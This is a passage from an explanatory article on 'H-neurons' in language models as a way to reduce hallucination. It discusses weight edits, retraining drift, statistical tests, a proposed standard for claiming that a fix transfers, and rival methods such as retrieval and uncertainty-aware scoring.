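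Scaling the neuron's up vector also works, because the activation is proportional to the up reading. Scaling the gate vector does not work, because the gate reading passes through a nonlinear function. For example, if the gate and up readings are both 2, the activation is 3.52. Halving the up reading halves the activation to 1.76, as intended, but halving the gate reading reduces it to 0.73 × 2 = 1.46.

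The edit also changes very few weights. Each neuron's output vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so turning down nine neurons changes 36,864 of the model's eight billion weights. Someone could publish the fix as the locations of the nine neurons and a scaling factor, and anyone with the same model could apply it in seconds.

The drawback of folding an edit into the weights is that it then applies to every token of every conversation. A company can't fold in a fix that acts only when a probe flags a likely hallucination, or one that uses different neurons for law and medicine, because the scaling factors then depend on the text. For these fixes, the software has to change activations while the model runs, and when it processes many users' requests together, it needs separate factors for each. The added arithmetic is negligible, and the probes that Obeso and colleagues built add almost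 no computation because they run in the same pass that generates the text. But software built for speed often combines several steps of a layer into one and gives no access to the activations in between, so someone would have to modify it.

### Every update reopens the question

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 in September. At that pace, a company would have to re-examine its fix several times a year.

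If the company keeps training an edited model, the edit can also come undone. Training changes each weight according to how much it affects the model's error *L*. For a neuron's output vector *d*, that effect is

∂*L*/∂*d* = *a* × ∂*L*/∂*y*

where *a* is the neuron's activation and *y* is the layer's output. The formula doesn't contain *d* itself. Even if the edit has set *d* to zero, training can build it up again whenever the neuron is active and its old output would reduce the error. The company would have to freeze those columns or reapply the edit after each round.

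A developer does not need to repeat the neuron search after every update, only when the old list of neurons fails on new labelled answers. Goodfire's probes kept working after training, which suggests that the old list will sometimes be good enough. A base model trained from scratch needs a new search.

Each edited version also needs tests of general ability, refusals and safety behaviour. In the original study, turning H-neurons up made models more willing to go along with harmful requests, so a developer can't assume these neurons affect only factual accuracy.

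Small tests can't establish that the damage is small. Suppose an edit changes whether the model's answer is right on 5% of questions, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. With *n* questions, the margin of error on the change in accuracy is about

1.96 × √(0.05/*n*)

The standard error of an accuracy score is about 2 percentage points on a test with 500 questions and 0.5 on one with 8,000. A 500-question test therefore can't rule out a one-point loss in accuracy, which could outweigh a small reduction in hallucinations.

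### A minimum test for a claim of transfer

No group seems to have published a standard for claiming that a hallucination fix transfers. The test proposed below is based on gaps in existing studies, and its thresholds are matters of judgement.

Adoption would start with tests on a held-out model family. Researchers would develop their procedure on some families and settle every choice, including the penalty, the number of neurons and the scaling factor, before running anything on another. To claim that the method transfers, they would repeat the search in the new family without adjusting the procedure. To claim that the neurons transfer, they would have to find the counterparts of the original neurons without using labelled errors from the new model, since using those errors would make it a new search.

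Changing the selected neurons would have to reduce hallucination more than changing random neurons from the same layers with similar average CETT scores and output vectors of similar length. Nineteen random sets are enough for a simple test, because selected neurons that were no better than the others would rank first among the 20 sets only one time in 20. A second control would use neurons that the search did not select but that correlate closely with the selected ones. If these worked just as well, the fix could still be useful, but the claim that the selected neurons are special would fail.

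Researchers would report correct, wrong and declined answers separately, on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. They would also compare the fix with a rule that declines whenever the model's confidence in its answer is low, set to decline equally often. Here are invented results for 1,000 answerable questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 600 | 400 | 0 |
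| Neuron fix | 595 | 335 | 70 |
| Matched random neurons | 596 | 396 | 8 |
| Confidence rule | 588 | 342 | 70 |

The neuron fix removes 65 wrong answers and loses 5 correct ones. It does better than the confidence rule, which removes 58 and loses 12. If the confidence rule had matched the fix, leaving 597 correct answers and 333 wrong ones, the fix would still have transferred, but there would be no reason to use it.

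Finally, the researchers would decide before they started how much ability the model could lose. A limit of one percentage point seems reasonable, both for correct answers and for each general benchmark, and the whole 95% interval for each loss should fall within it. Goodfire's trained Gemma would fail this requirement because of its drop on MMLU.

No published study of H-neurons meets all of these conditions. Meeting them would take a lot of work for a small research group, but little extra work for a company that already runs thousands of test questions on each new model.

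### Simpler rivals

Retrieval gives the model relevant documents along with the question. It is the only common method that can supply a fact the model never learned, and it works with closed models. But the documents may be wrong or out of date, and the model may contradict them. Checking an answer after the model writes it takes more work. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which may need several searches.

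Another approach changes what developers reward. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue that ordinary benchmarks encourage guessing because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and penalizing mistakes to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

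*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the probability of being correct, *p*, is greater than the required confidence, *t*. If the required confidence is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would have an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answered, so it should decline. Under ordinary scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, its expected score from guessing would be 0.6, and it should always guess.

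If the net score on Anthropic's factual tests is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, it implies a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. Hospitals would probably want a higher threshold and quiz players a lower one. A stated threshold can vary with the user, whereas a neuron edit folded into the weights is the same for everyone. But stating a threshold helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right and has been trained to act on that estimate.

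The cheapest rival is output confidence, which beat hidden-state probes in most of the models that Roy and colleagues tested.

| Method | What the developer needs | Can supply a missing fact | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A collection of documents | Yes | A search and a longer prompt |
| Rewarding admissions of uncertainty | The ability to train the model | No | None |
| Output confidence | Token probabilities | No | Almost none |
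| Internal probe | Activations | No | Almost none |
| Folded neuron edit | Weights | No | None |

One clear advantage of neuron edits over training is that someone who can't afford to retrain an open-weight model can still turn down a few of its neurons. The most likely users are therefore small developers who build on other companies' models, rather than the companies themselves. But those developers can also use retrieval and confidence scores, which don't require them to maintain a list of neurons.

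### Could the method still become standard?

Developers already use the same training algorithms on models whose individual weights have nothing in common. Companies could likewise adopt the same search for H-neurons, without a shared list of neurons, if they had common question sets and an agreed test.

Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's behaviour about as compactly as SAE features do, so a company could skip training an SAE for every model. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without any labelled examples, using automated descriptions of what activates each neuron and what it adds. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the same approach worked for hallucination, it would remove the most expensive part of the search, which is labelling examples. But it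 may well not work, because an invented date looks like any other date, whereas harmful text is usually recognisable from its wording.

Companies may also build most of the necessary tools for other reasons. Once a company's software can read activations to catch misuse, adding a hallucination probe requires little more than labelled data to train it.

The opposing view is that better training will make neuron-level fixes unnecessary. A company that controls a model's training can teach it to decline when it is unsure, which requires no extra computation per answer and no list of neurons to update. Goodfire's work offers a way to use the model's internal signals during training. On this view, H-neurons would help researchers study why models hallucinate but would never be used in a product.

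Training hasn't got that far yet. In Goodfire's experiment, it accounted for only 10 of the 58 points when the probes were switched off, and Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers from memory than the model before it. Further progress in training could replace permanent neuron edits more easily than probes. A permanent edit makes a small, fixed change to how the model behaves, and training can make the same change while adjusting billions of other weights to limit the damage. Training can't fully replace a probe, because users will want to know which answers to doubt as long as the model makes any mistakes.
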